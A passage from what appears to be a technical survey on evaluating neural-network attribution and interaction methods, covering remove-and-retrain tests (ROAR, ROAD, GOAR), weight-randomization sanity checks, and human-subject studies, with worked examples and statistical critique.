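Retraining takes so much computation that later studies often used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2019) compared eight methods on CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap. Each method was tested at five shares of removed pixels, with three retrainings per share, which took 120 networks per collection. Removing the half of the pixels that IG ranked highest left the objects in the paper's example images recognisable. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps from a late layer of the network, covered the objects completely and did much better in the comparison.

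In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) found an even flatter curve. When they removed pixels in the order IG ranked them, accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone. They concluded that IG does not identify the features that contribute to the prediction.

If accuracy barely changes after pixels are removed and the network is retrained, this can mean that the removed pixels were unimportant or that others could replace them. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so if a method picks out important pixels that are scattered across an object, a retrained network can still recognise the object from the pixels in between.

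### Four datasets for a pair

ROAR removes features in the order of a single ranking, which says nothing about how they act together. For a pair of features a and b, a tester can instead train models on four versions of the data: with both features, without a, without b, and without either. The interaction formula then applies to the accuracies:

second difference = accuracy(all) − accuracy(without a) − accuracy(without b) + accuracy(without both)

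Suppose two on-off features, a and b, take all four combinations equally often, and the label is their exclusive-or. Neither feature alone helps predict the label, so removing one harms the retrained model as much as removing both. If b is an exact copy of a, and the label equals a, removing either one does no harm. The table adds a case in which the label equals a and b is unrelated.

| Label | All | Without a | Without b | Without both | Second difference |
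|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of a and b | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | +50 |
| Equal to a, with b a copy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | −50 |
| Equal to a, with b unrelated | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

An ordinary ROAR curve can't distinguish these cases reliably. If the tester removes a and b in one step, accuracy falls from 100% to 50% in all three. If the tester removes a first, the curve is 100%, 50%, 50% for both exclusive-or and the unrelated feature, and the tester can tell those two apart only by retraining with only b removed.

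A positive second difference means the features are more useful together than their separate uses suggest, and a negative one means they can replace each other. Its sign can differ from that of the interaction effect in the model. For exclusive-or, the interaction effect at a = b = 1 is −2 from a baseline of zero, while the second difference in accuracy is +50 percentage points, so a tester who compared the signs would mark a correct method as wrong.

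The size of the second difference can mislead too. Networks with and without an interaction can fit the copies perfectly, as with the earlier pair of features that always had the same value. The second difference is −50 for all of these networks, because it describes the data and not the network.

Accuracy also involves a threshold. Suppose the label is the majority vote of three independent on-off features. The vote count is the sum of the features, but the best possible accuracy is 100% with all three features and 75% with either two or one. The second difference for any pair is therefore +25 percentage points. The interaction comes from the scale of the output, as it did with the rounded questionnaire answers.

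Noise is a further problem, because the second difference combines the errors of four accuracies. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, averaging five runs per dataset still gives the second difference a standard error of about 0.9 points, which could easily hide a weak interaction.

The cost rises quickly with the number of features. Testing every pair among n features takes

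1 + n + n(n − 1)/2

datasets. That is 56 for 10 features and 5,051 for 100, or 280 and 25,255 trained models at five runs each. A tester can save most of this by choosing, say, the 20 pairs with the largest surpluses and 20 random pairs as a control. This needs at most 121 datasets, however many features there are.

Another way to reduce retraining is to train a single model that can handle missing features. In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) describe EVAL-X, a variant of ROAR that trains one model on inputs with each feature masked half the time. The same model could provide all four accuracies for every pair. With 100 features, however, its training inputs would almost never have only one or two features missing, so the training masks for a pair test should remove fewer features.

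The four-dataset design works best for tables, where a and b are the same two columns in every row. Words and pixels don't have fixed roles like this. To test "not" and "good", the tester would have to remove them wherever they occur, and the gaps would give the new model information.

### Retraining on simulated interactions

Janizek and colleagues adapted ROAR to interactions in their study of Integrated Hessians, and they included CD. They drew ten independent features from a normal distribution and made the label a weighted sum of 20 interactions, chosen at random from the 45 possible pairs. They used five kinds of interaction in turn:

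- the product of the two features
- the larger of the two
- the smaller of the two
- the cosine of their sum
- the hyperbolic tangent of their sum, an S-shaped curve.

A three-layer network predicted the labels with a correlation above 0.99.

Each method then ranked the interactions in every sample. Janizek and colleagues removed the top-ranked ones step by step, retrained the network and recorded how quickly its error rose. The other methods were the Shapley interaction index (estimated by sampling), neural interaction detection, the second derivative at the input, and the version of CD for ordinary networks.

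Integrated Hessians did better than CD on all five kinds of interaction. The comparison with the Shapley interaction index is less clear. The text says that Integrated Hessians beat every existing method on every kind, but the caption of the plot for the hyperbolic tangent makes an exception for the sampled Shapley index, which takes far more computation.

This result is evidence against using CD to rank interactions, and unlike the small hand-set examples, it comes from trained weights. But it doesn't show what went wrong. Ranking by CD's group scores would favour pairs with large separate effects, while ranking by its surplus could miss interactions, as it does on the AND neuron. The other retraining experiments in this section tested neither CD nor ACD.

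The benchmark's features are independent, so it avoids the problem of redundancy. Removing an interaction is still harder than removing a feature. With 20 interactions among ten features, deleting both members of a pair would also destroy about seven of the other 19 interactions on average. The benchmark therefore depends on a simulation, where the tester knows the formula and can change a single term, which isn't possible with real data.

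A tester who knows the formula, however, has less need to retrain the model. Janizek and colleagues also compared the methods' scores directly with the true interactions on two smaller simulated datasets, one with products and one with minima and maxima. Integrated Hessians again performed best. Such a direct comparison takes less computation than a retraining curve and is easier to interpret.

### The new model is not the explained model

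Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR measures the accuracy of a different model from the one the attributions describe. They argue that the test is still meaningful because, if accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy doesn't fall, they say, the features may have been useless or redundant.

Redundancy can make a false explanation look better than a true one. Suppose the data contain a, its copy b, and two unrelated features c and d, and the network uses only a. A faithful explanation gives all the credit to a and none to the other three. After the tester removes a, the retrained network learns to use b, and accuracy stays at 100%. Since b, c and d are tied, b may be removed last, in which case accuracy doesn't fall until all four features are gone. If the tester instead follows a false explanation that credits both a and b,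 accuracy falls to 50% after two removals.

Hooker and colleagues propose that, for models that explicitly select their features, the tester remove every input the original model doesn't use, here b, c and d, before retraining, so that the new model can't switch to them. They consider this step unnecessary for neural networks, which let all features contribute. But a network can also learn to give one of two copies almost no weight. To apply the remedy, the tester would then have to know which inputs the network doesn't use, which the attribution method was supposed to reveal.

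Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give an even simpler counterexample. The input is two independent coin flips, and the label equals the first. One explanation scores the flips (2, 1) and another (1, 2), depending on which flip the model supposedly uses. Removing the top-ranked flip leaves 50% accuracy in the first case and 100% in the second.

If we replace the first score in each explanation with the sum of both scores, and the second with slightly less than that sum, both explanations become, say, (3, 2.9). The first flip then always has the higher score, so accuracy is always 50% and the average ROAR result improves. But the new scores are the same whatever the model uses, so they no longer contain any information about the model.

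### When the mask gives away the answer

Retraining adapts the new model to the altered images, but it also allows the model to learn from the alterations. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which a network classifies whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good attribution method marks the object's pixels, and the tester paints over them. The paint is on the same side as the object was, so the new network can still answer correctly. ROAR would therefore give the method a very bad result for marking the right pixels.

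Rong and colleagues split the information about the class in an altered image into three terms:

information in altered image = feature information + mask information − mitigator

Feature information is what someone who already knows the mask can learn about the class from the remaining pixels. Mask information is what the shape of the mask alone indicates about the class. The mitigator is what someone who already has the altered image could still learn about the class from the mask.

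In the left-or-right task, the class carries one bit of information. The remaining background contains no information about the class, so feature information is 0. The mask shows which side was removed, so mask information is 1 bit. A uniform patch of paint makes the mask visible in the altered image, so the mitigator is 0 and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the tester could fill the gap undetectably, the mitigator would be 1 bit and the total would be 0, which is correct.

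This leakage may also contribute to IG's poor results on photographs. Khakzar and colleagues note that IG's maps partly resemble the image itself, so the gaps IG leaves could outline the bird that the new network has to recognise.

Rong and colleagues developed ROAD ("remove and debias"), the test used in the H-Sets experiments, to address leakage. It replaces removed pixels with noisy estimates based on neighbouring pixels, which makes the mask much harder to detect. Rong and colleagues found that retraining then made little difference to the results, so ROAD skips it and saves up to 99% of the computation. The ranking of attribution methods also depended less on whether the most or the least relevant pixels were removed first, which had previously changed the ranking considerably.

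ROAD is still used, for example in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), where a variant of IG had the best combined ROAD score on three ImageNet classifiers. But filling gaps from neighbouring pixels relies on the smoothness of images, and Park and colleagues point out that it doesn't work for other kinds of data. In text, for example, averaging two neighbouring words doesn't produce a word.

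Leakage isn't a concern when the tester removes a fixed pair of columns, because the mask is the same for every row and so carries no information about the class. It becomes a concern when the tester instead removes each example's own top-ranked pair.

### Smooth maps have an advantage

In a CIFAR-10 test by Zhang and colleagues, two methods that produce smooth maps did slightly better than their own method, which produces more detailed maps. The difference disappeared when they blurred their own method's maps, although blurring adds no information about the network.

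Song and colleagues examined this effect systematically. They rely on the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal can't add information about its source. Blurring an attribution map without looking at the model therefore can't add information about the model, so a better ROAR result after blurring doesn't prove that the explanation is more informative.

The experiment used two types of blur on the attribution maps. One averages neighbouring scores, and the other replaces each score with the highest one nearby. Testing each blur on nine kinds of map and three image collections, with 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels removed, gave 81 comparisons per blur.

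| Test | Averaging helped | Highest nearby score helped |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

ROAD therefore doesn't remove this advantage. Grad-CAM was the main exception, because its maps are so coarse that further blurring changes little. Among the unblurred maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods, depending on the collection and the share of features removed.

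A defender of ROAR could reply that blurring does improve a map. Like blurring, averaging several noisy measurements adds no information, but the average is usually closer to the truth than any single measurement. The data processing inequality doesn't rule out such an improvement, so the 81 comparisons can't show whether the blurred maps were better explanations or only got better results.

In a more decisive experiment, Song and colleagues removed pixels from the CUB-200 bird photographs, either one by one at random or as a single random rectangle. Neither choice depends on the model, so smoothness cannot improve either one. The table shows accuracy after retraining.

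| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Removing a random rectangle is far more destructive than removing scattered pixels, because it leaves no pixels in between from which the network can reconstruct the missing content. This is a serious problem for testing group scores. A method such as ACD builds connected patches, so it would benefit from their shape even if the patches were chosen at random. The usual comparison with scattered random pixels would therefore be unfair to methods that score single pixels. A better control for a group method is to remove random patches of the same shapes and sizes.

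Song and colleagues don't want researchers to give up ROAR. They recommend reporting the smoothness of each method's maps next to its result, and not ranking methods by ROAR alone. Their experiments cover only images, and they expect the bias may look different in text.

### Moving the data instead of deleting features

Park and colleagues criticise ROAR because it removes each feature either completely or not at all. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in the first feature and by 2 in the second, and either difference is enough to separate them. One explanation scores the features (1, 2) and another (2, 1). The first matches the real differences, but ROAR gives both explanations the same result because the features are again redundant, so accuracy falls only when both are removed.

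ROAR also depends on the coordinates used to represent the inputs. If a tester rotates them so that a single new feature captures the whole difference between the classes, deleting that one feature removes the difference. The rotation leaves the classes as far apart as before but changes the ROAR curve.

Their alternative, geometric remove-and-retrain (GOAR), works as follows:

1. Treat the attribution scores of an input as a direction, and move the input a certain distance against it.
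2. Add a little noise and clean up the result with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data. This brings the input back to something realistic and hides traces of the scores that the new model could exploit.
3. Retrain the model on the moved inputs.
4. Repeat with larger distances, and count every input that the retrained models have misclassified at least once.

In a test with 64 features, Park and colleagues mixed the correct direction with increasing amounts of random noise. GOAR's results got worse as the noise increased, while ROAR and ROAD gave the same results at every noise level.

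They also used simple models with known weights, such as logistic regression, on two real tabular datasets and a synthetic one. For each dataset, they calculated the correlation between the harm each attribution method caused in the test and its agreement with the known weights. When agreement was measured by the overlap in top-ranked features, the correlations were 0.97, 0.95 and 0.66 for GOAR, and −0.75, −0.63 and −0.87 for ROAR. ROAR's correlations were also negative for the other five measures of agreement, so methods closer to the known weights tended to do worse in ROAR.

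This is strong evidence against using ROAR to compare methods on such data, but weaker evidence that GOAR can replace it in general. GOAR needs a good diffusion model for each kind of data. Park and colleagues report that cleaning up CIFAR-10 once takes three to four minutes on a single graphics card. They concede that deleting pixels is acceptable if the aim is to rank individual pixels.

GOAR does not help with interactions as it stands. It needs one number per feature to define a direction, and a pair's score doesn't determine how far to move each member. A tester could divide the score between the two members, but an interaction would then look the same as two separate effects. Testing pairs still requires the four datasets.

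## Randomizing the model's weights

ROAR retrains the model to test whether the deleted features carried information. Randomization tests instead check whether an explanation depends on what the model learned, by replacing the learned weights with random ones. If a method gives much the same scores for a trained network and for one with random weights, its scores can't describe what the network learned.

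*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced these tests for saliency maps, which are pictures that show an attribution for every pixel. The paper compares methods that fail them to an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in an image without using a model. The outlines can look like a good explanation because the outlined object is often the one the network recognised.

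### Three ways to destroy what the model learned

Adebayo and colleagues proposed three tests:

1. **Cascading randomization.** Replace the weights of the output layer with random ones and compute the explanation again. Then randomize the layer below as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
2. **Independent randomization.** Randomize one layer at a time and keep the trained weights everywhere else.
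3. **Label randomization.** Shuffle the labels of the training data and train a new network until it has memorised them, with a training accuracy above 95%. Compare its explanations with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

They randomized weights in Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and in small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They shuffled labels only for the small networks. Four measures of similarity compared the maps:

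- the rank correlation of the scores with their signs removed
- the rank correlation with the signs kept
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the averages, variances and covariance of small windows in two images
- the correlation between the edge directions in the two maps.

All four are 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for unrelated noise.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed however many layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever it passes back through a ReLU, which gives cleaner pictures. For one skeletal X-ray, it produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate the patient's age and a completely random network.

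For IG, the result depended on the measure. In its map of one photograph, the bird was still recognisable after several stages of randomization, and every measure except the signed rank correlation reflected this similarity. The signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Shuffling the labels had a similar effect, changing the signs but leaving the shape of the digit visible.

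### When chance is not zero

A linear network shows why IG gets two different results. With a black baseline, a pixel's score is its brightness times its weight. Randomizing the network changes the weight but not the brightness, so black pixels score 0 in both the trained and randomized networks.

Suppose a share p of the pixels belongs to the digit, all equally bright, and the two networks have unrelated weights. Without signs, the expected rank correlation for a large image is

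3(1 − p) / [3(1 − p) + p²],

which is 0.98 when the digit covers a fifth of the image. With signs, it is 0.

Adebayo and colleagues checked their similarity measures by comparing maps with random noise, which gave values near 0. That check doesn't account for the similarity two maps have because they explain the same input. A better reference is the similarity between the explanations of two separately randomized networks. In the example, this would also be 0.98 without signs, which would show that the measure can't detect the change. If the reference stays near 1 even with signs, as it would for an edge detector, the method itself is insensitive to the weights.

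*A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) replied to an early version of this work. According to a later review of the dispute, it showed that IG passes the cascading randomization test when the signs of its attributions are kept.

### Groups, surpluses and merges

To apply the tests to group scores, a tester can proceed as follows:

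1. Choose the groups before computing any scores, for example all pairs of neighbouring words.
2. Score these groups in the trained network and in several randomized copies.
3. Compare the group scores, the surpluses and the merge order separately, because one can change while another stays the same.
4. Compare the randomized copies with each other to find the chance level.

If the method chose its own groups in each network, the tester would have two lists of different groups and no scores to compare. Comparing groups of the same size also helps, because longer phrases may get larger scores in any network, and this alone would raise the correlation.

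Merge order needs its own measure, such as the share of intermediate groups that two hierarchies have in common, excluding single words and the whole sentence. For short phrases, hierarchies often agree by chance. The words in "not very good" can merge in only two ways, "not very" first or "very good" first, so two unrelated hierarchies agree half the time.

For longer sentences, suppose that neighbouring groups merge in random order. A group of k words then appears in the hierarchy with probability 1/k if it touches one end of the sentence, and 2/[k(k + 1)] if it touches neither. Adding up the squares of these probabilities over all possible groups gives the expected number of shared groups.

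| Compared | Measure | Value if the explanations are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of fixed groups | Signed rank correlation | 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.33 for 10 groups and 0.10 for 101 |
| Surpluses | Share with the same sign | 50% if both signs are equally common |
| Top three of 28 pairs | Share of pairs in common | 11% |
| Merges in a four-word phrase | Share of groups in common | 42% |
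| Merges in a 20-word sentence | Share of groups in common | 21% |

These values are only a guide, because overlapping groups don't vary independently and ACD extends high-scoring groups instead of merging at random. The randomized copies provide a chance level that accounts for both.

There appears to be no published randomization test of the CD and ACD methods themselves. The ACD study used partly randomized models, but its purpose was to test whether people could identify the more accurate model.

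The closest existing case is a test of Hierarchical Shapley (h-Shap) in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022). h-Shap divides an image into quadrants, computes each quadrant's Shapley value, and subdivides only the quadrants with sufficiently high values. Teneggi and colleagues trained a network to detect, with over 99% accuracy, whether a picture of coloured shapes contained at least one cross, and then randomized all its weights at once. They report that the maps from h-Shap and five other methods degraded completely, so all six passed the test.

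The evidence is a set of example maps, with no similarity score or chance level. The experiment also doesn't test merge order, because h-Shap always divides an image the same way and the weights can affect only which branches it follows.

### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some methods failed the randomization test because of the tasks used. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network relies on it and a network with random weights may respond to it too. Correct maps for the two networks could then look alike, even if the method depends on the weights.

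They therefore designed tasks for which a trained network should respond to different things from a random one:

- telling whole digits from digits without their bottom half
- identifying either the digit or a shape added to the same picture
- classifying a pair of small photographs when only one of them determines the label.

Guided backpropagation now gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks. In the tasks with several objects, it highlighted the object that determined the label. Yona and Greenfeld see no reason from these tests to prefer the plain gradient, and suspect the tests are too weak to distinguish existing methods.

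Their examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation never responds to what a network has learned. But they don't make its maps more useful in the cases where it failed. Someone looking at the X-ray map, for example, still couldn't tell whether the network had been trained.

Someone testing interaction scores can choose a task that avoids this problem. In the identity-rule language, only the first two symbols determine whether a string is valid. A 20-symbol string has 190 pairs of symbols, so a random ranking would put the first two symbols at the top about once in 190 strings. If a method ranks that pair first for the trained network but not for networks with random weights, the input they share can't explain the result.

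### Noise looks like sensitivity

Randomization tests favor explanations that change when the model's weights are randomized, so they can also favor noise. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove that uncorrelated noise minimizes the expected size of SSIM, a measure of similarity between maps, when the averages of the maps are fixed and their covariance can't be negative.

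Suppose we add fresh random noise to each output of an edge detector. If the edge map has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 9, the maps from before and after randomizing the weights have an expected correlation of about 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The edge detector would seem to depend strongly on the weights, although it never uses them.

Binder and colleagues compared the randomization results with an occlusion test, which replaced high-scoring regions with blurred copies, on three ImageNet classifiers. Guided backpropagation had done worse than the gradient, gradient × input and IG under randomization, but it clearly beat all three in the occlusion test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which could explain why the gradient methods did well under randomization. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the occlusion test isn't a perfect standard either, and they conclude that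 testers should use randomization only to decide whether a method passes, not to rank the methods that do.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One was to average the explanations of 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them. For the noisy edge detector, this would reduce the noise variance from 9 to 0.18 and raise the correlation from 0.1 to 0.85, revealing that the detector's output doesn't depend on the model's weights.

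In their experiments, averaging made the maps of gradient methods look much more similar after randomization but barely affected guided backpropagation. Still, the largest difference in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so this kind of noise accounts for only a small part of the difference.

Their other version doesn't compare the maps directly. It measures the entropy of the scores, which is high when the scores are spread over many different values, and computes

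(entropy after randomization − entropy before) / entropy before.

Guided backpropagation did better than the gradient methods by this measure. However, if four scores change from 3, 1, 0, 0 to 0, 0, 1, 3, their entropy stays the same, so the test shows no change even though the ranking is reversed. It would therefore be a poor test of interactions, where it matters which features belong together.

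Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the three versions on a scale from 0 to 1. At least one of their versions scored higher than the original in all 16 combinations of data, network and methods. However, the highest rating was 0.74, and many differences were smaller than the reported spread. All the explanation methods they examined changed to some extent, so all passed the yes-or-no test.

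### The order of the layers

Cascading randomization starts at the output, so the lower layers keep their trained weights until late in the test. If these layers filter out the background of a photograph, the background still doesn't affect the output after the upper layers become random. Binder and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation should therefore still give the background a low score.

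Strong signals also tend to survive randomization. Suppose two equally large sets of neurons connect to the next neuron through random weights, and one set's activations are five times as high as the other's. When the stronger set's contribution to that neuron is positive, the weaker set's contribution exceeds it only about 6% of the time. In one network with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, Binder and colleagues found that the outputs before and after randomizing a single layer were still clearly correlated.

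Hedström and colleagues therefore recommend randomizing the weights from the input upwards or comparing only the trained network with a fully random one. They found that the order affects how methods rank, but say that randomizing from the input upwards needs more study.

Similarity after randomization can still be a fault of the method. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes two thirds of its score to the neuron directly below and one third to the other. If the top layer gives the whole score to one neuron, then four layers down the neuron on that side has a score of 0.506 and the other has 0.494, so the method has lost almost all information about the top layer.

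Rules that pass only positive shares backwards can behave this way. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) studied such modified backpropagation rules in *When Explanations Lie* and, according to Binder and colleagues, suggested discarding methods that fail the randomization test. To decide whether a method is at fault, a tester can mask the same features before and after randomization. If the features' effects on the output have changed but the scores have not, the method has missed the change.

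CD works from the input to the output, so cascading randomization leaves its group parts unchanged in the layers that are still trained. As a result, the average correlation across runs can be misleading. Suppose the parts that CD assigns to different groups in the last hidden layer differ only in size. Random output weights then either preserve or reverse the order of all the group scores, with equal probability. The correlations are 1 or −1 and average 0, even though no run changes the ranking except to reverse it. The tester should report the individual runs as well as their average.

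### Why passing proves little

The exclusive-or network ReLU(a + b) − 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1) shows how a wrong method can pass the randomization test. CD gives this network only zeros. The table gives CD's scores at a = b = 1 after two kinds of randomization. In the middle row, the output weights are random, changing from 1 and −2 to 0.7 and 0.4. In the last row, the first layer is random too, and the network computes 0.7 · ReLU(a − 0.5b) + 0.4 · ReLU(−0.3a − 0.6b).

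| Network | True interaction effect | CD: a, b, pair | CD's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | −2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Random output weights | 0.4 | 0.9, 0.9, 1.8 | 0 |
| All weights random | −0.35 | 0.7, 0, 0.35 | −0.35 |

CD's group scores change in both cases, so CD passes a test based on them. Its surplus doesn't change when only the output weights are randomized, because the surplus is already 0 in each of the two hidden neurons, so a test of the surplus would catch the problem. After full randomization the surplus also changes, so CD would pass that test even though it missed the interaction in the trained network.

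Occlusion and build-up use only the model's outputs, so they usually pass if randomization changes how the model responds to masking. But their surpluses for two features always have opposite signs, so passing doesn't show which one to use. A useless method can also pass. For example, it could seed a random number generator with the model's weights and report the output as scores. New weights would change every score, but none of the scores would describe the model's computation.

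Label randomization has the same limitation. A network that memorises shuffled labels may contain many interactions of its own, so a correct surplus has to change but needn't shrink. Training on data without interactions, as in the earlier adaptation of the language-model audit, is a stricter test because it checks the size of the surplus.

A tester can also treat each randomized network like a hand-set one and compare the surplus with the true interaction effect, rather than only checking whether the surplus changed. In the table, CD gives the wrong surplus for the first two networks and the right one for the third.

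## Tests with people and human labels

Researchers also test explanations on people, or against labels people gave to words, phrases and image regions. They use four tasks that measure different things, although papers often report them together.

| Task | What success requires | How a false explanation could succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a model's output | The explanation helps people work out what the model will do | It gives away the answer |
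| Choose the more accurate of two models | The explanations of the two models differ in a way that people associate with accuracy | It looks more sensible for the better model |
| Rank explanations by trust | People find the explanation convincing | It highlights what people expect |
| Match human labels | The scores agree with people's judgements of the same words or regions | The model disagrees with people, and the explanation hides this |

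Asking people to predict a model's outputs tests faithfulness most directly, because their predictions can be checked against the actual outputs. Asking them to choose between models tests it weakly. Trust rankings and label matching measure plausibility.

### Choosing the more accurate model

In the study that introduced ACD, Singh and colleagues used a survey to compare it with CD, IG and occlusion. They recruited eleven graduate students at their university, all of whom had taken a machine learning class. For each of three datasets, they prepared a good model and a weakened copy with some of its weights randomly permuted.

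| Dataset | Weights permuted | Accuracy of the good model | Accuracy of the weakened copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 25% | 85.8% | 79.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 25% | 97.7% | 79.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.8% | 42.8% | 32.3% |

Each question showed students how both models had handled the same two examples, and students chose the model they thought was more accurate overall. One model was right only on the first example and the other only on the second, so students couldn't just pick the model that had answered correctly. Every student answered three questions for each combination of method and dataset, 36 in total.

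On the film reviews, students did better than chance only with ACD and CD. ACD's lead over IG and occlusion was statistically significant, but its lead over CD was not. On the digits, ACD performed about as well as the other methods. On ImageNet, students beat chance only with ACD, but its leads over the other three methods had p-values between 0.07 and 0.15, which Singh and colleagues call "statistically suggestive".

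Eleven students and three questions give 33 answers per method and dataset. If everyone guessed, the share of correct answers would have a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 33) = 0.087,

so a 95% interval around 50% would extend about 17 percentage points in each direction. For the difference between two methods, the margin is about 24 points.

The real uncertainty is larger because the answers aren't independent. Each student answered several questions, and all of them saw the same three sets of examples. If different students' answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.2, the 33 answers give only as much information as 11 independent ones, and the margin of error around 50% grows from 17 to 30 percentage points. All four methods also used the same examples, so students may have carried an answer over from one method to another, which would make differences between the methods harder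 to detect.

The study therefore can't show whether ACD's hierarchy adds anything to CD's scores. Even the two significant results on film reviews have several possible explanations. Unlike the single-word displays, ACD's display included groups of words, and students may have benefited from any sensible grouping. A fairer control would show the same kind of hierarchy with different scores. Singh and colleagues built one for another experiment in the same paper, using occlusion scores to merge the features, but didn't include it in the survey.

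To succeed at this task, a method has to depend on the model's weights. An edge detector would produce the same picture for both models, so students could only guess. But the scores don't have to be right. A program could signal which model is better, for example by highlighting emotional words only for that one, much as Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system highlights punctuation when the model is wrong.

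A faithful method can also fail this test. Students had to decide which explanation seemed to come from a better model, but an accurate model may use features that look odd to a person. Also, if permuting 0.8% of the weights changes the output without visibly changing which regions matter, correct explanations of the original and permuted models could look the same.

In their 2021 chapter, Singh and colleagues call this experiment a "reality check". It tests whether the explanations are useful for comparing models, but it can't confirm any particular group score.

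### Ranking explanations by trust

In the second part of the survey, the students saw one prediction explained by all four methods and ranked the explanations by how much each one made them trust the model. They did this for three examples from each dataset. All the predictions were correct and came from the good model, as the instructions stated.

ACD averaged 3.5 on ImageNet, on a scale where 4 is best and random ranking would average 2.5, so students must have ranked it first at least half the time. Its lead over every other method was significant on the film reviews and on ImageNet (p < 0.005). On the digits, only its lead over occlusion was significant.

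Jin and colleagues used the same kind of ranking to test SOC and SCD, their methods that average over sampled contexts. For a BERT transformer fine-tuned on film reviews, people ranked SOC significantly higher than ACD and GradSHAP, which combines IG with Shapley values. For an LSTM that identifies relations between people and organisations, they ranked SCD significantly higher than CD and a method that feeds only the phrase to the network. Jin and colleagues don't report how many people took part.

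The film-review part of this study was better controlled than the ACD survey. All four methods scored the phrases of the same parse tree, which divides a sentence into nested phrases, so SOC couldn't win just because it displayed groups. However, in both studies the researchers had developed the winning method themselves, and neither ranking shows whether the scores were correct.

Another weakness is that the surveys showed only correct predictions. More trust is desirable when a model is right, but a good explanation should reduce trust when the model relies on something irrelevant. A method that always highlighted sensible words would do well in both surveys but would mislead someone checking a faulty model. A more informative survey would include wrong predictions and measure whether trust falls for them.

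### Predicting the model's output

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its outputs on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured how much explanations improve such predictions. They tested 32 undergraduates, some of them twice, on two neural networks, one that classified film reviews and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

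They used two designs. In forward simulation, participants predict outputs for inputs that come without an explanation:

1. Study 16 examples with the model's predictions.
2. Predict the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. Study the original 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. Predict the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In counterfactual simulation, participants see an input, its true label and the model's prediction, and then predict the model's output for an edited version of the input. They do this once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with one.

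In both designs, the improvement between the two rounds measures the effect of the explanation. Hase and Bansal never explained the inputs for which participants had to predict the model's output, because some explanations reveal that output. They required an answer for every input, so a method couldn't benefit from covering only easy cases. They used equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions, so guessing the true label would give only 50% accuracy. In the counterfactual test, the edit changed the model's prediction half the time.

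They compared LIME, which fits a linear model around the input, with four other methods. Anchor finds a simple rule under which the prediction rarely changes. The prototype method shows a similar known case. The decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that reverses the prediction, and the composite method combines the other four. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, first by dataset and then by type of test.

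| Method | Film reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only LIME's gain on the income data and the prototype method's gain in the counterfactual test were statistically significant. Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses, but the 95% margins still ranged from 8 to 13 points. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so these two gains need replication.

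Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. These ratings didn't reliably predict whether participants got the counterfactual question right. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. A small relationship is still possible, but this result is a reason to measure what people can predict rather than rely on trust rankings.

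A low gain doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. Some participants in the forward test found it hard to remember what they had learned because they couldn't look back at the examples. A correct explanation may also be too complicated to use, or it may describe one input but give little information about others.

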